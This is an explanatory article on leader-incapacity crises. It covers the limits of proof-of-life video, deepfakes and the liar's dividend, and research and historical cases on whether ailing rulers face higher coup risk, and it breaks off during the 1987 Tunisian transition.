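# Leader incapacity, unverifiable footage and coup risk

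## What is a leader-incapacity crisis, and where does verification fail?

A leader-incapacity crisis is a period when a ruler cannot exercise the powers of office, or many people suspect this, and only a small circle can find out for certain. Soldiers, ministers and foreign governments have to act without that certainty.

In a hypothetical case, a president has not appeared in public for seven weeks. State television broadcasts forty seconds of silent video: the president sits at a desk, signs a paper and nods to someone off camera. That evening, a decree over his signature dismisses the general who commands the capital's garrison. The general calls his battalion commanders and tells them that the president is dead and the decree is a forgery. His named replacement calls them too. By midnight the commanders must obey one man or the other, and the video is most of their evidence.

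Parts of this happened in Cameroon in the summer of 2026. Novinky's *Nejstaršího prezidenta světa už dva měsíce nikdo neviděl* (2026) reported that President Paul Biya, 93, had been out of public view for two months when orders in his name put new people in key army posts and promoted five colonels to brigadier general. One of the five went straight back to commanding the presidential guard. Michelle Gavin wrote in *Leaders’ Medical Secrecy Harms Public Trust*, a Council on Foreign Relations essay, that nobody could tell whether the decrees arriving from Switzerland came from Biya or from powerful members of his inner circle. Biya came home in August and, according to allAfrica's *Cameroun* (2026), was still in office on 6 November.

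### Incapacity, coups and proof of life

Incapacity here means a ruler's inability to exercise the powers of office because of illness, injury, captivity or an unannounced death. The law may not recognise this until long after it happens. A constitutional amendment of April 2026 gives Cameroon's vice president a role in the succession if the president dies, resigns or becomes permanently incapable. But according to EconoTimes' *Cameroon’s Law Gives Biya Choice Over Vice President and Succession* (2026), permanent incapacity counts only once the Constitutional Council has ascertained it, and President Biya had not appointed a vice president. Under rules like these, a ruler could be unconscious for weeks and still legally hold full power.

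A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the sitting ruler. This definition follows Powell and Thyne (2011), whose paper *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* presents a worldwide dataset of coup attempts. They include only overt attempts, and they count an attempt as successful only if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. They exclude plots and rumours because the press often misses them and governments have reason to invent them as an excuse for repression. Popular uprisings are not coups, since their participants come from outside the state. Coups and popular uprisings both belong to the wider category of irregular removal, which covers any loss of office outside the established rules.

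Some actions taken when a ruler is sick resemble a coup but don't meet the definition. Ministers who ask a court to declare the president unfit are using a legal process. Aides who keep issuing decrees in a dying president's name may have taken all of his power, but they have not openly tried to unseat him.

Verification fails when the available evidence cannot settle whether a ruler is alive, able and free. The failure is always specific to particular people, since the president's nurse may be certain of the answer while the battalion commanders are still in doubt.

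The usual remedy is proof of life, a term from kidnapping cases for evidence released to show that a person was alive at a given time. A hostage's family may ask for only that, but soldiers and citizens who demand proof of life from a ruler generally want much more. Much of the confusion in these crises comes from expecting one short video to provide it.

### What a video can settle

Biya's return on 20 August 2026 showed that he was alive, but not whether he was well enough to govern. Journalists from the news agency AFP noted his arrival themselves (Oduah, 2026, *Cameroon President Paul Biya returns to country after 73 days away*). Their account mattered because outsiders could not independently verify the state media's footage of the scene, according to a summary of New York Times reporting, *Cameroon’s Paul Biya Returns Home After Lengthy Absence* (2026). *Cameroon's President Biya returns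 after a long stay abroad raises health concerns* (Akua, 2026) reported that he waved to supporters from his car, that the pictures did not show him coming down the steps of the plane, and that he gave no briefing.

*Was the footage made recently?* If the footage is genuine and shows that morning's newspaper on the invented president's desk, it can't have been filmed before that morning. But the newspaper doesn't help viewers judge whether he could read it or knew what he was signing.

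*Is the ruler able to govern?* To judge this from footage, a viewer looks for speech, attention and responses to other people. On 8 August 2026 Iran's Mehr news agency released a clip of Mojtaba Khamenei, who had become supreme leader in March, apparently talking to a group of men around him. A man who can do that has at least some of his faculties. But Xinhua noted in *Iranian news agency releases rare video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba* (2026) that Mehr did not say when or where the clip was recorded, so it was evidence of his condition only on some unknown day. Even a dated conversation would be weak evidence of fitness for office, which involves following a long briefing, remembering it and making decisions.

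*Is the ruler free?* The BBC journalist Alan Johnston appeared in an online video on 1 June 2007, some weeks after unconfirmed reports that his kidnappers in Gaza had murdered him. The video was good evidence that he was alive, but he remained a captive until 4 July. Plotters holding a president could have him record a fluent, freshly dated appeal for calm that would pass the other three tests. Freedom is the hardest of the four to show on film, because whoever is coercing the ruler can stand behind the camera.

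The date of a recording matters more than it seems to, because a ruler who appears healthy, lucid and walking freely among friends in undated footage could have died last week.

### Fakes, denials and old recordings

Synthetic media are images, sound or video that AI has generated or substantially altered. A deepfake is synthetic media in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) describes one technique behind the early examples, in which two neural networks work against each other. A generator produces samples that imitate a body of real material, and a discriminator judges how good the imitations are. The generator uses those judgements to improve. *The Liar’s Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) also mentions newer methods and observes that amateurs can now do quickly and cheaply what used to take professionals much time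 and money. If a president fell silent, his staff would be well placed to fake footage of him because they would have years of his speeches to train a model on.

Viewers may accept fake footage as real, and the effect depends on who made it. A fake made by the palace may lead officers to keep obeying a president who has died, while an enemy's fake showing the president dead or surrendering may lead them to desert him when he is healthy.

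Viewers may also reject real footage as fake. Many in Gabon probably did so with President Ali Bongo's new year's address, shortly before the failed coup attempt of January 2019. According to MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad*, forensic analysis has not shown the address to be a deepfake. Because viewers can make this mistake, a person can benefit from dismissing genuine evidence as fake, which Chesney and Citron called the liar's dividend. They argued that such dismissals become more plausible as the public learns more about deepfakes, so warnings about fabrication can also make real evidence easier to dismiss.

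Chesney and Citron had in mind a person accused of wrongdoing who dismisses a genuine recording of it as fake. The experiments by Schiff and colleagues also concern politicians who deny scandals. But with proof of life, the ruler wants people to believe the recording, and a rival benefits if they don't. The rival may also sincerely think the recording is fake, and would then benefit from the liar's dividend without lying.

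Old genuine footage can pass as new without any AI. Mehr presented the twelve-second Khamenei clip as the first video of the new leader, but experts and ordinary Iranians soon recognised an old recording of him sitting on a carpet among his students, as IsraelInfo's *«Первое видео» с Моджтабой Хаменеи оказалось старыми кадрами из Кума* reported. Schiff and colleagues class real material taken out of context among "cheapfakes", together with crude splicing and editing. Software that looks for traces of AI generation will find none in such a clip, because the pictures are real and only the implied date is false. Catching it takes someone who has seen the recording before, or a trustworthy record of when it was made.

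Finally, footage may be genuine, recent and correctly understood, and still harm the ruler because it reveals weakness. In this case, the people who released it made the error. The psychiatrist Jerrold Post told VOA, the American broadcaster, that a public image of serious illness can greatly diminish a leader's attractiveness, and that leaders know this intuitively. This makes it hard for their staff to decide what to release. A long unscripted appearance is the best evidence that a ruler can govern, but it is also the most likely to reveal that he can't. A short, silent, carefully framed clip avoids that risk, but it looks very much like what officials with something to hide would release.

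### Who knows what

A ruler's doctors, relatives, guards and private secretaries see him in person, or notice when they stop seeing him. Everyone else sees only what these people choose to release. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, reason that insiders will probably detect a life-threatening illness before the public does, and will move to protect their own interests before the public finds out. How much earlier they know depends on the disease. Cancer is hard to hide from people who see the patient every day, but a sudden infection may surprise the inner circle too.

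Insiders also have reasons to keep what they know secret. UIA's *Leadership impaired by illness*, an entry in an encyclopedia of world problems, describes doctors who go along with misleading bulletins, willingly or not, and aides who take part in the cover-up to protect their positions. The entry also describes some relatives and colleagues who learn nothing. Even a minister may therefore be relying on the same video as the public.

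The battalion commanders in the invented case are in the most uncomfortable position, because their weapons may decide the outcome but they have no access to the sickroom. Foreign governments also lack access, which is why spying on the health of other countries' leaders is an established part of intelligence work.

This limits what a deepfake could do. Even a very good one would not fool the ruler's nurse. Insiders will watch the broadcast anyway, because it helps them guess what everyone else will believe, and therefore whether soldiers will still obey orders issued in the ruler's name.

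### From absence to an attempt at power

The fear about unverifiable footage assumes a sequence of events. A ruler's absence creates doubt, which changes the judgement of elites (the officers, ministers and other powerful people the ruler depends on). Someone then attempts to take power and succeeds or fails. The sequence can stop at any step, and evidence for one step is not evidence for the next.

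Absence does not always produce serious doubt. Biya had been spending long periods in Europe for years, and his office announced the 2026 trip as "a brief private stay". Officials used to carrying on without a ruler may infer little from another few weeks' absence. A coup attempt can also cause an absence, as when plotters have already locked the ruler up.

Whether doubt about a ruler's health changes supporters' judgement depends on what they expect to receive. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's account, a ruler stays in power with the support of a winning coalition, drawn from the selectorate, which is everyone with at least a nominal say in choosing the ruler. In an autocracy the coalition is usually small, and its members stay loyal largely because they expect private rewards to continue. A dying ruler cannot promise that, and the next one may well bring in other people. Bueno de Mesquita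 and Smith argue that once supporters suspect an illness, they want more now in return for staying. A ruler with money can pay them, so suspicion need not lead to desertion. In Cameroon, supporters had begun making these calculations by late July 2026, when Africa Intelligence's *Speculation surrounding Paul Biya ignites succession battle* (2026) described supporters of the president's wife, Chantal Biya, quarrelling among themselves while the presidential clan rallied round Franck Biya.

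A rival explanation is that colleagues remove a sick ruler because he governs badly, not because they are unsure of his condition. If most ailing rulers fall this way, footage matters much less, because even a completely convincing video would not fix his policies.

Officers who change their judgement about the president must still coordinate before they attempt a coup. A colonel who is privately certain that the president is dead still risks execution if he acts while the other colonels believe otherwise, or while they agree with him but each thinks he is the only one. The plotters need common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. An essay from the Hoover Institution describes the opening for a popular revolt in much the same way, as a moment when people see that the ruler is close to death and believe that those who keep the ruler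 in office see it too. A broadcast reaches all of these people at once, and each of them knows that it does. A video can therefore affect coordination separately from its effect on private doubts, either by reassuring everyone together or by giving them all the same reason to suspect that the leader is dead or incapacitated.

Whether a coup attempt succeeds depends on people who had no part in planning it. Loyal units can fight, or stay in barracks and wait to see who wins. The men who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 kept him from power for three days, which counts as a failure under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule. Their dataset omits crises that end before a coup attempt because the ruler comes home, buys off his doubters or gives way to lawful pressure. Coup counts are therefore a poor guide to how often doubt about a ruler arises, and how often it passes without a coup attempt.

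## Are ailing rulers more likely to be overthrown?

Ailing rulers are probably more likely to be overthrown, at least if overthrow includes every way of losing office to domestic opponents. A ruler who is about to die of a long illness is several times more likely to lose power this way than a healthy one. The evidence on coups alone is weaker. When a ruler dies in office, the regime usually survives, which at first seems to conflict with the idea that dying rulers are in danger.

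### What a supporter loses when the ruler is dying

Suppose the general who commands the capital's garrison has belonged to the president's winning coalition for ten years. He has a villa, a share of the customs revenue and a good post for his son. A rival now offers him more money than the president pays. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that the general should consider how likely he is to keep his place afterwards, not just this year's payment.

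A rival needs the general's help to carry out a coup, but once in power he can replace the people who helped him with others he trusts more. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith set the general's chance of surviving this reshuffle at W/S, where W is the size of the winning coalition and S is the size of the selectorate. If a ruler needs 1,000 supporters and can recruit them from 100,000 people, the general's chance is 1 in 100.

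An established president finished his own reshuffling years ago. For simplicity, the model treats the general's place as safe for as long as this president lives. Let h be the probability that the president survives into the next period. If he dies, a successor reshuffles the coalition and the general is back to a chance of W/S. By staying loyal, he therefore keeps his place with probability

h + (1 − h)W/S.

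To find what loyalty gains him, subtract the W/S chance he would have under the rival:

h + (1 − h)W/S − W/S = h(1 − W/S).

With W/S at 0.01, a president with a 99% chance of surviving has a loyalty advantage of 0.98. If his chance of surviving falls to 50%, the advantage falls to 0.495. If he is certain to die, the advantage is zero, and the general may as well support whoever pays him the most today.

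The advantage lets the president pay his supporters less. If a place in the coalition will bring the general $10 million in future private rewards, and the general values future money as much as present money, a healthy president can pay him up to $9.8 million less than the rival offers today and still keep him. If the president has a 50% chance of surviving, he can offer only $4.95 million less. He then has to find another $4.85 million for this general, and a similar amount for everyone else he depends on.

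Illness weakens a democratic leader less. If W/S is 0.5, her advantage is only 0.495 when she is healthy, and it falls to 0.25 when her chance of surviving is 50%. Her supporters also have less to lose, because a leader who needs many people rewards them mostly with public goods, which they would still enjoy outside the coalition. A new autocrat has little loyalty to lose either, since his supporters don't yet know which of them he will keep. On this theory, a bad diagnosis does the most harm to an autocrat who has been secure for years.

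Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2017), in *Political Succession*, concluded from a formal model that combines coups, rebellions and everyday challenges that a greater risk of one increases the risk of the others. For instance, soldiers who expect to gain nothing from next year's government are less willing to fire on a crowd this year. They cite the Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986 as chronically ill rulers whose supporters stood aside.

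### Where doubt comes in

The general doesn't know h, so he acts on his own estimate of it. If that estimate is wrong, a healthy ruler can face the same problems as a dying one.

Even a healthy president can lose half his loyalty advantage with a battalion commander who thinks there is an even chance that he is already dead. If the commander believes that the president, if alive, is perfectly well and has a 99% chance of surviving, the commander's overall estimate of h is half of 0.99, or 0.495. This gives a loyalty advantage of 0.49, almost the same as for a president whom everybody knows to have a 50% chance of surviving.

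Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, expect supporters to watch for signs such as a leader's absence from public view, advanced age, and frequent visits to doctors at home or abroad. Insiders usually know more than the public, so people will have different estimates of h on the same evening.

Proof of life can only partly correct a low estimate of h. A convincing video made this morning would persuade the commander that the president is alive, but h concerns the future, and a man with advanced cancer can also make a convincing video.

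The same reasoning could apply to a captured ruler, who, like a dead one, can't hand out rewards. Matthews (2025), in *If You’ll Be My Bodyguard*, studied coups between 1950 and 2017 and found that they were significantly more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the incumbent. One possible reason is that his supporters lose hope. Another is that plotters strong enough to get past the presidential guard would probably have won anyway.

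### What happened to 1,473 leaders

An ideal test would compare what supporters believed about a ruler's health with what they then did, but such records exist for a few rulers at most. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith say they cannot systematically measure who knew what when, because leaders try to stop the information from spreading, so in their 2018 study they worked backwards from rulers' deaths.

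The researchers began with Archigos, a standard dataset of when and how national leaders took and left office. For leaders who died in office or within ten years of leaving it, they searched obituaries for the cause of death. Of 1,048 such leaders, 446 died of chronic conditions such as cancer, 122 of acute illnesses such as infections, and 191 by violence. Deaths attributed to "natural causes" or a "heart attack" were hard to classify, since either phrase could describe the end of a long illness or a sudden collapse. The coders could not classify 198 deaths as either chronic or acute.

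Each leader then received a score for closeness to death in every year of his rule. The score is 1 in the calendar year of his death, one half the year before, one third the year before that, and zero if he had more than five years left. The main analysis covers 1,473 leaders, of whom 1,220 lost office through domestic removal. Leaders who died in office do not count as removed, and they leave the data at that point because nobody can know whether their colleagues would have removed them later.

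Leaders who died of chronic illness faced nearly four times the risk of domestic removal in the year of their death that healthy leaders faced. For leaders who died of other natural causes, the risk that year was about two and a half times that of healthy leaders. The coefficients imply that a leader one year away from death by chronic illness faced a little under twice the normal risk. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report similar results in an appendix when they use a broader definition of illness, use a different measure of democracy, and exclude leaders in their last permitted term.

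"Domestic removal" is a much broader category than overthrow, however. Most cases are regular departures such as election defeats, and the authors also count retirements as regular removals. Under that coding, a prime minister who resigned because she had cancer would raise the measured risk of removal from illness, even though nobody had deserted her.

Only 186 cases are irregular removals, and these include mass protests and rebellions as well as coups. A leader one year from death by chronic illness faced about a 70% higher risk of irregular removal. The estimate is not significant at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.09), and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 7% lower risk to roughly three times the normal risk. The data therefore suggest that illness makes overthrow more likely, but they are also compatible with no effect.

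The true effect may be larger than the estimate. When plotters kill a ruler, no one can tell when he would have died naturally, so Bueno de Mesquita and Smith treat him as healthy. If soldiers shot a dictator with terminal cancer during a coup, he would count as a healthy ruler who was overthrown. When the authors left out rulers who had passed the normal life expectancy, the effect of chronic illness became highly significant.

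The true effect may also be smaller than the estimate, because losing power can harm a person's health. A deposed president who develops heart disease in prison and dies two years later will appear in the data as close to death when he fell. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith treat illness as a random shock, because nobody chooses to fall ill. That is reasonable for most cancers, but less so for conditions that prison or exile could bring on.

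If supporters desert a ruler because they expect a death, an illness they can see coming should put the ruler at greater risk of removal than a sudden one. Chronic illness does raise the risk of regular removal, while other illness has almost no effect. For irregular removal, however, the coefficients for the two kinds of illness are almost the same, 1.019 and 0.991. A real difference may be hidden because the "other" group includes all the unsorted heart attacks and natural deaths, some of which must have ended long illnesses. Even so, there is no sign in the study that visible illness provokes more overthrows than hidden illness.

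Age gives the theory better support. A government can hide a ruler's illness but usually not the ruler's age, so everyone can use age to estimate how long the ruler has left. Ten more years of age raised the risk of irregular removal by about 60%, but raised the risk of regular removal by only about 10%. Supporters looking ahead to the ruler's death would produce this result, but so would younger officers tired of waiting for promotion.

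The authors write that illness is most dangerous in autocracies, but their evidence for this is thin. They tested whether the effect of illness on domestic removal changes with the size of the winning coalition, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction. But overthrow is already far more common in autocracies. In the states with the smallest coalitions, 46% of leaders who left office did so irregularly, compared with less than 1% in those with the largest. If illness raises the risk by the same proportion everywhere, nearly all of the extra overthrows will happen in autocracies.

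### Do sick rulers fall because they govern badly?

The rival explanation is that sick rulers fall because they govern badly. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call this the "diminished capacity" account and take it seriously, citing case studies by Robert Robins and Jerrold Post that describe how illness and the effort to conceal it damage government.

The two accounts imply different patterns of economic growth. If sick rulers govern badly, growth should fall as they approach death. If they are buying loyalty they used to get for free, they should spend more on supporters and the public. They may also loosen political controls, since a dying ruler can win support that way and leave his successor to deal with the consequences. In that case, growth should hold steady or rise.

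Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared each country with itself over time, using 7,096 country-years. Growth was about 2.2 percentage points higher than expected in the year when a ruler died of a chronic illness. There was no clear change when rulers died of other natural causes. They conclude that the data do not support the diminished capacity hypothesis.

That conclusion is somewhat too strong. Annual growth is a crude measure of how well a person governs. A president who can't follow a briefing may mishandle a war or appoint an incompetent army chief, and neither mistake will necessarily affect that year's national income. The sick rulers in the data may also be unrepresentative. The same study found that leaders are more likely to lose office when growth is poor. If colleagues remove sick rulers faster during recessions, those who remain in the data will tend to be the ones with stronger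 economies.

Still, the diminished capacity account most naturally implies a fall in growth, and none appeared. Supporters' expectations could therefore be part of the explanation, and footage can change those expectations.

### A newer test that counts coup attempts

In their 2022 paper, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied coups directly, using Powell and Thyne's records of successful and failed attempts, which covered 7,432 country-years in 162 countries. They counted a leader as sick if he went on to die of a chronic disease within five years. They also replaced their old five-point scale of coalition size with a continuous one from 0 to 1.

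The estimated effect of a sick leader on the yearly probability of a coup attempt is

−0.094 + 0.611W − 0.602W²,

where W now stands for a country's position on the new scale. In the middle of the scale, at 0.5, this comes to about +0.06, so a sick leader adds roughly six percentage points to the chance of a coup attempt that year. That is a large increase for such a rare event. The effect is positive between about 0.19 and 0.83 and negative outside that range. At the very bottom of the scale, where the most closed autocracies are, a sick leader appears to lower the chance of a coup attempt by nine points.

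The figure for the bottom of the scale is too uncertain to take literally, because it is significant only at the 10% level and depends on fitting one smooth curve to all the countries in the data. But it does not fit the simple loyalty formula, in which rulers with tiny coalitions have the most to lose from illness. The coup risk of sick rulers seems to be concentrated in regimes where the ruler depends on more people than a junta does but fewer than an elected government does.

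Bueno de Mesquita and Smith offer two explanations. First, members of middle-sized coalitions have the most to gain from changing the system because they are the worst rewarded: private benefits are spread thinly among them, and public benefits are still meagre. Second, rulers who see a coup coming try to stop it. When the estimated risk of a coup was high, leaders with middle-sized coalitions tended to shrink them, which they interpret as purges. If a purge succeeds, no coup appears in the data, however close one came. The army appointments made in Paul Biya's name during his absence in 2026 may have been a similar precaution, if he made them.

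The second explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Frequent coups against sick rulers would support the theory, while a lack of coups could also fit it, because the rulers might have seen the danger and acted. The paper accepts that its models predict coups poorly, and says this is to be expected if leaders respond to threats.

### What follows when the ruler dies in office

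Other research examines what happens after a ruler dies. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, argued that most changes of leader in a dictatorship create an opening for regime change, but that death in office does not. They studied all 79 dictators who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012, and summarised their results in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* The regime, meaning the group in power and the rules it governs by, was still intact the following year in 87% of cases and after five years in 76%. When leaders left office in any other way, only 43% of regimes lasted a year and 32% lasted five.

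Of the 79 dictators who died in office, only about five (6%) died in a year when a coup took place. For dictators who left office in other ways, the figure was 32%. Mass protests were also much rarer after a death. When a regime did collapse after its leader died, a new dictatorship followed more often than a democracy.

The two authors have published different figures elsewhere. *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, an article carried by Madan, also counts 79 dictators, but covers 1946 to 2014 and puts the share of surviving regimes at 92%, without defining how long a regime had to last to count as surviving. It seems to be the earlier article, since it gives Robert Mugabe's age as 91 and the Good Authority piece gives it as 92. Michigan State University's press release, *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), gives 87% and an end year of 2012, like the Good Authority summary.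 The 87% figure is safer to use because it has a stated time limit. The difference is about four regimes, and the coup figures are the same in both articles.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute this stability to the officials a dead ruler leaves behind, who had the chance to turn against him and chose not to. They would lose their privileges if the system collapsed, so they have good reason to agree quickly on a successor. In Uzbekistan in 2016, rumours that Islam Karimov was gravely ill circulated for weeks before his death. Under the constitution, the chairman of the Senate should have taken over, but the elite passed power to the prime minister, and the transition was uneventful.

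According to Good Authority, 22% of highly personalised dictatorships, which lack a strong party or a politically active army, collapsed when the leader died, against 6% of dictatorships with stronger institutions. Recent coups or protests also raised the risk. Clear succession rules help regimes survive, as the monarchies show.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, found a similar pattern among long-serving rulers in more recent decades. They examined 181 authoritarian leaders, excluding monarchs, who held power between 1992 and 2019. Of those who ruled for at least twenty years, 31% died in office, 24% fell to popular revolts and only 10% were removed by coups. Many of these rulers were old, and some must have been ill for a long time, yet their inner circles rarely moved against them unless crowds were already protesting.

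### Why both sets of findings can be true

The group of 79 includes only rulers who died in office, so it leaves out any ruler whose colleagues overthrew him while he was ill. The supporters of every ruler in the group stayed loyal, or at least failed to remove him, until he died.

Some invented numbers show how much difference this can make. Suppose that 100 dictators fall gravely ill. Their colleagues overthrow 30 of them, and the other 70 die in office. Coups follow four of those 70 deaths. A researcher who studies only deaths in office will correctly report a coup rate of about 6%. A researcher who follows all 100 dictators from the day of diagnosis will count 34 coups.

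Mugabe is a real example of a ruler who left the group this way. In 2016 the Good Authority article named Zimbabwe as a country at higher risk of instability if he died in office. The army removed him the following year. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith attribute his removal to his failing health and the fear that his wife would succeed him. If so, his illness contributed to his overthrow, but a count of deaths in office would not include his case.

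The rulers who died in office were also unusually secure. They had held power for 16 years on average, compared with seven for dictators who left in other ways. A ruler who has lasted that long has probably already removed most of the people who could overthrow him, so the calm that follows his death may have little to do with his health.

The comparison of 6% with 32% is less informative than it looks because the "other exits" include coups, along with civil wars and foreign intervention. A dictator removed by a coup always leaves in a year with a coup, so part of the 32% follows by definition. A better comparison would be with the coup rate in years when the ruler neither died nor left office. The 6% figure is still useful because it is low enough to rule out the common belief that a dictator's natural death will usually lead to a coup.

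The two teams also measure different outcomes. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith look at whether the leader lost his job, while Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's survival figures are about the regime. If generals replace a sick president with the defence minister, the president has lost his job but the regime may be intact. An ailing ruler could therefore be in serious danger from insiders who will keep the regime running without him.

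Once a government has announced a ruler's death and shown the coffin, everyone knows that he is gone and that the search for a successor has begun, so the elite can bargain openly. In the weeks before the announcement, they may not know whether there is a vacancy, and a minister who starts looking for a new patron too early could be killed for it. We can therefore infer little about those weeks from calm after an announced death.

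### Evidence from rumours

The two studies examine actual illness and death, not public uncertainty about them. A healthy ruler whom half the country believed dead would count as healthy in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's data and would not be among the other study's 79 dead dictators. Any conclusion about doubtful footage therefore has to be inferred from these results.

Share prices in Indonesia come closer to measuring doubt about a ruler's health. Fisman, in *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, used six episodes of rumours about President Suharto's health between 1995 and 1997. Olken explains the method in *Corruption Lecture 4*. An Indonesian consultancy had rated companies from 0 to 4 by how close they were to Suharto, with 4 for firms owned by his children, other relatives and childhood friends. If investors thought those connections were valuable and would end with him,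 the well-connected firms should have lost more value than the others whenever his health was in question.

Firms with stronger connections lost more in all six episodes. Each extra point on the scale was associated with an additional loss of 0.24 to 0.95 percentage points, and the result was significant at the 10% level or better in five of the six. In the early July 1996 episode, a firm with the top rating did almost four percentage points worse than a firm with no connections.

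These investors had no access to Suharto's doctors and were reacting to news and rumour. They lowered their estimate of what his favour would be worth in future, much as the loyalty formula would suggest. But selling shares is anonymous and carries little risk, unlike joining a coup, and Suharto remained in power through all six episodes.

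## How did regimes cope with a sick, dead or missing ruler before synthetic media?

Individual crises show who knew what about a ruler's health and what they then did, which share prices in Jakarta do not. None of the ten crises in the table is known to have involved AI-made footage.

| Ruler | What officials hid | Who knew early | Proof offered | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodrow Wilson, United States, 1919 | A severe stroke | His wife, doctor and secretary | Vague bulletins, one bedside visit | He finished his term |
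| Hafez al-Assad, Syria, 1983–84 | A heart attack | His brother, senior colleagues, Moscow | A statement about an appendectomy | His brother tried to take power and failed |
| Habib Bourguiba, Tunisia, 1987 | Little, since his decline was public | Much of the country | A certificate that he was unfit | His prime minister replaced him |
| Kim Jong Il, North Korea, 2008 | A reported stroke | Unknown | Photographs | He ruled until his death in 2011 |
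| Lansana Conté, Guinea, 2008 | How ill he was | Much of the capital | A minister's assurance | A coup within hours of the announced death |
| Umaru Yar'Adua, Nigeria, 2009–10 | How ill he was | A few relatives and aides | A radio interview | Parliament gave his deputy his powers |
| Bingu wa Mutharika, Malawi, 2012 | His death | Family, ministers, security chiefs | A statement that he was ill | His deputy took office two days later |
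| Hugo Chávez, Venezuela, 2012–13 | Details of his cancer | Family, close colleagues, Cuban doctors | Photographs from his bed | His chosen successor took over |
| Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedow, Turkmenistan, 2019 | Why he had vanished | Unknown | An undated television montage | He reappeared |
| John Magufuli, Tanzania, 2021 | His illness | A small circle | The prime minister's word | His deputy took office |

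Armed units moved on the capital or the palace in Syria, Guinea and Tunisia, but doubt about whether the ruler was alive does not seem to have been the cause in any of the three.

### Rivals who already knew

Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, had a heart attack in November 1983. Abdul Halim Khaddam, then foreign minister, describes the day in memoirs excerpted in Al Majalla's *Killings and corruption*. Khaddam found Assad in intensive care, pale but smiling, and worried about a meeting with Lebanon's president the next day. Khaddam called in the army's chief of staff. Then Assad's younger brother Rifaat, who would later try to replace him, arrived to see him. Khaddam also told the Soviet ambassador, and a team of Soviet doctors flew in.

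According to *How did the Butcher of Hama find himself back in Damascus*, an opinion column in Yeni Şafak, the government publicly said on 18 November that Assad was back at work after having his appendix out. The Israeli newspaper Maariv then reported that he was in a coma. Neither story matches Khaddam's account, in which Assad was conscious and talkative.

Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, which guarded the capital. Time's *His Brother's Keeper* put their strength at 280 tanks and 15,000 troops. Country Studies' *1982 - 1987 Political Developments*, a US Library of Congress history, describes how Rifaat covered Damascus with his own portrait and in February 1984 sent his men to positions around the city. Units loyal to the president confronted them, and someone fired shots near the palace. Assad recovered enough in March to appoint three vice presidents, including Rifaat. In May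 Assad relapsed and Rifaat tried again, surrounding the radio and television stations. A week of fighting in Latakia killed nine officers and about 200 soldiers. By the end of the month Rifaat had left for Moscow.

The sources disagree about the sequence. New Lines' *A Once Powerful Patriarch Returns to an Unrecognizable Syria* dates Rifaat's order to seize Damascus to 30 March and puts the vice presidencies after the brothers settled their quarrel. In its account, the president put on his uniform, drove to Rifaat's headquarters with his son and announced, "I am the regime!"

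Rifaat had learned about his brother's condition at the bedside, and a bulletin or video could not have added to what he knew. He misjudged how long his brother would live. His soldiers may have known less, so seeing the president in uniform could have mattered a great deal to them. Assad evidently thought that the wider public still needed convincing. Country Studies reports that in 1985 he gave a series of speeches to students, soldiers and party members, partly to dispel the impression that he was an ailing figurehead.

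In Guinea, the coup came after officials had told the truth about President Lansana Conté. He had been ill for years, and people in the capital, Conakry, had learned to look for signs of his condition. *Guinean media at near-standstill after president's death* (Keita, 2008) reports that in October 2006 he missed his televised Independence Day address for the first time. The state newspaper printed his remarks instead, and two journalists were suspended after the text ran without his photograph. International Crisis Group's *Guinea* (2009) adds that he usually drove through the capital after an illness to show himself, but in late November 2008 he didn't. On 16 December a minister said on national television that Conté had recovered.

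That month the weekly La Lance printed a front-page photograph of a haggard Conté. Its editor, Souleymane Diallo, told Keita that callers had been telling the paper every night that the president was dead, and that he wanted to clarify the matter. An officer of the presidential guard summoned Diallo and called the picture "shocking". The photograph was genuine proof that Conté was alive, but it also showed anyone planning for his death that he might die soon.

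He died on 22 December. Early the next day Aboubacar Somparé, the president of the National Assembly and lawful successor, announced the death on television with the prime minister and the army chief beside him. Within hours a group of junior and middle-ranking officers declared the constitution suspended. Soldiers loyal to Somparé held parts of the city for a day or so before his side gave in.

Better information would not have removed the causes of this coup. Crisis Group found that officers had begun serious planning for a takeover before it was clear how serious Conté's last illness was. A mutiny in May had given some of them control of most of the army's weapons. Somparé was unpopular, and his opponents argued that he had no right to the presidency because the Assembly's own mandate had expired a year earlier. Arieff and Cook (2009), in *Guinea's 2008 Military Coup and Relations with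 the United States*, note that many observers had predicted a coup, and that Conté himself had seized power in 1984 after his predecessor died during medical treatment in the United States. The announcement of Conté's death probably determined the timing, because every plotter learned from it at once that the moment had come. Hiding the death for a week might have given the generals time to disarm their juniors, or it might only have delayed the coup by a week.

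### A doctors' certificate in Tunisia

President Habib Bourguiba was officially 84 in November 1987, and nobody doubted that he was alive. Meisler (1987), in *Tunisia Calm as Bourguiba Is Replaced*, reports that a photographer took his picture at the palace on Friday morning as he met his new prime minister, General Zine el Abidine Ben Ali. Troops surrounded the palace after midnight. At six that morning a panel of doctors issued a report on the president's health, and half an hour later Ben Ali announced that he was taking over.

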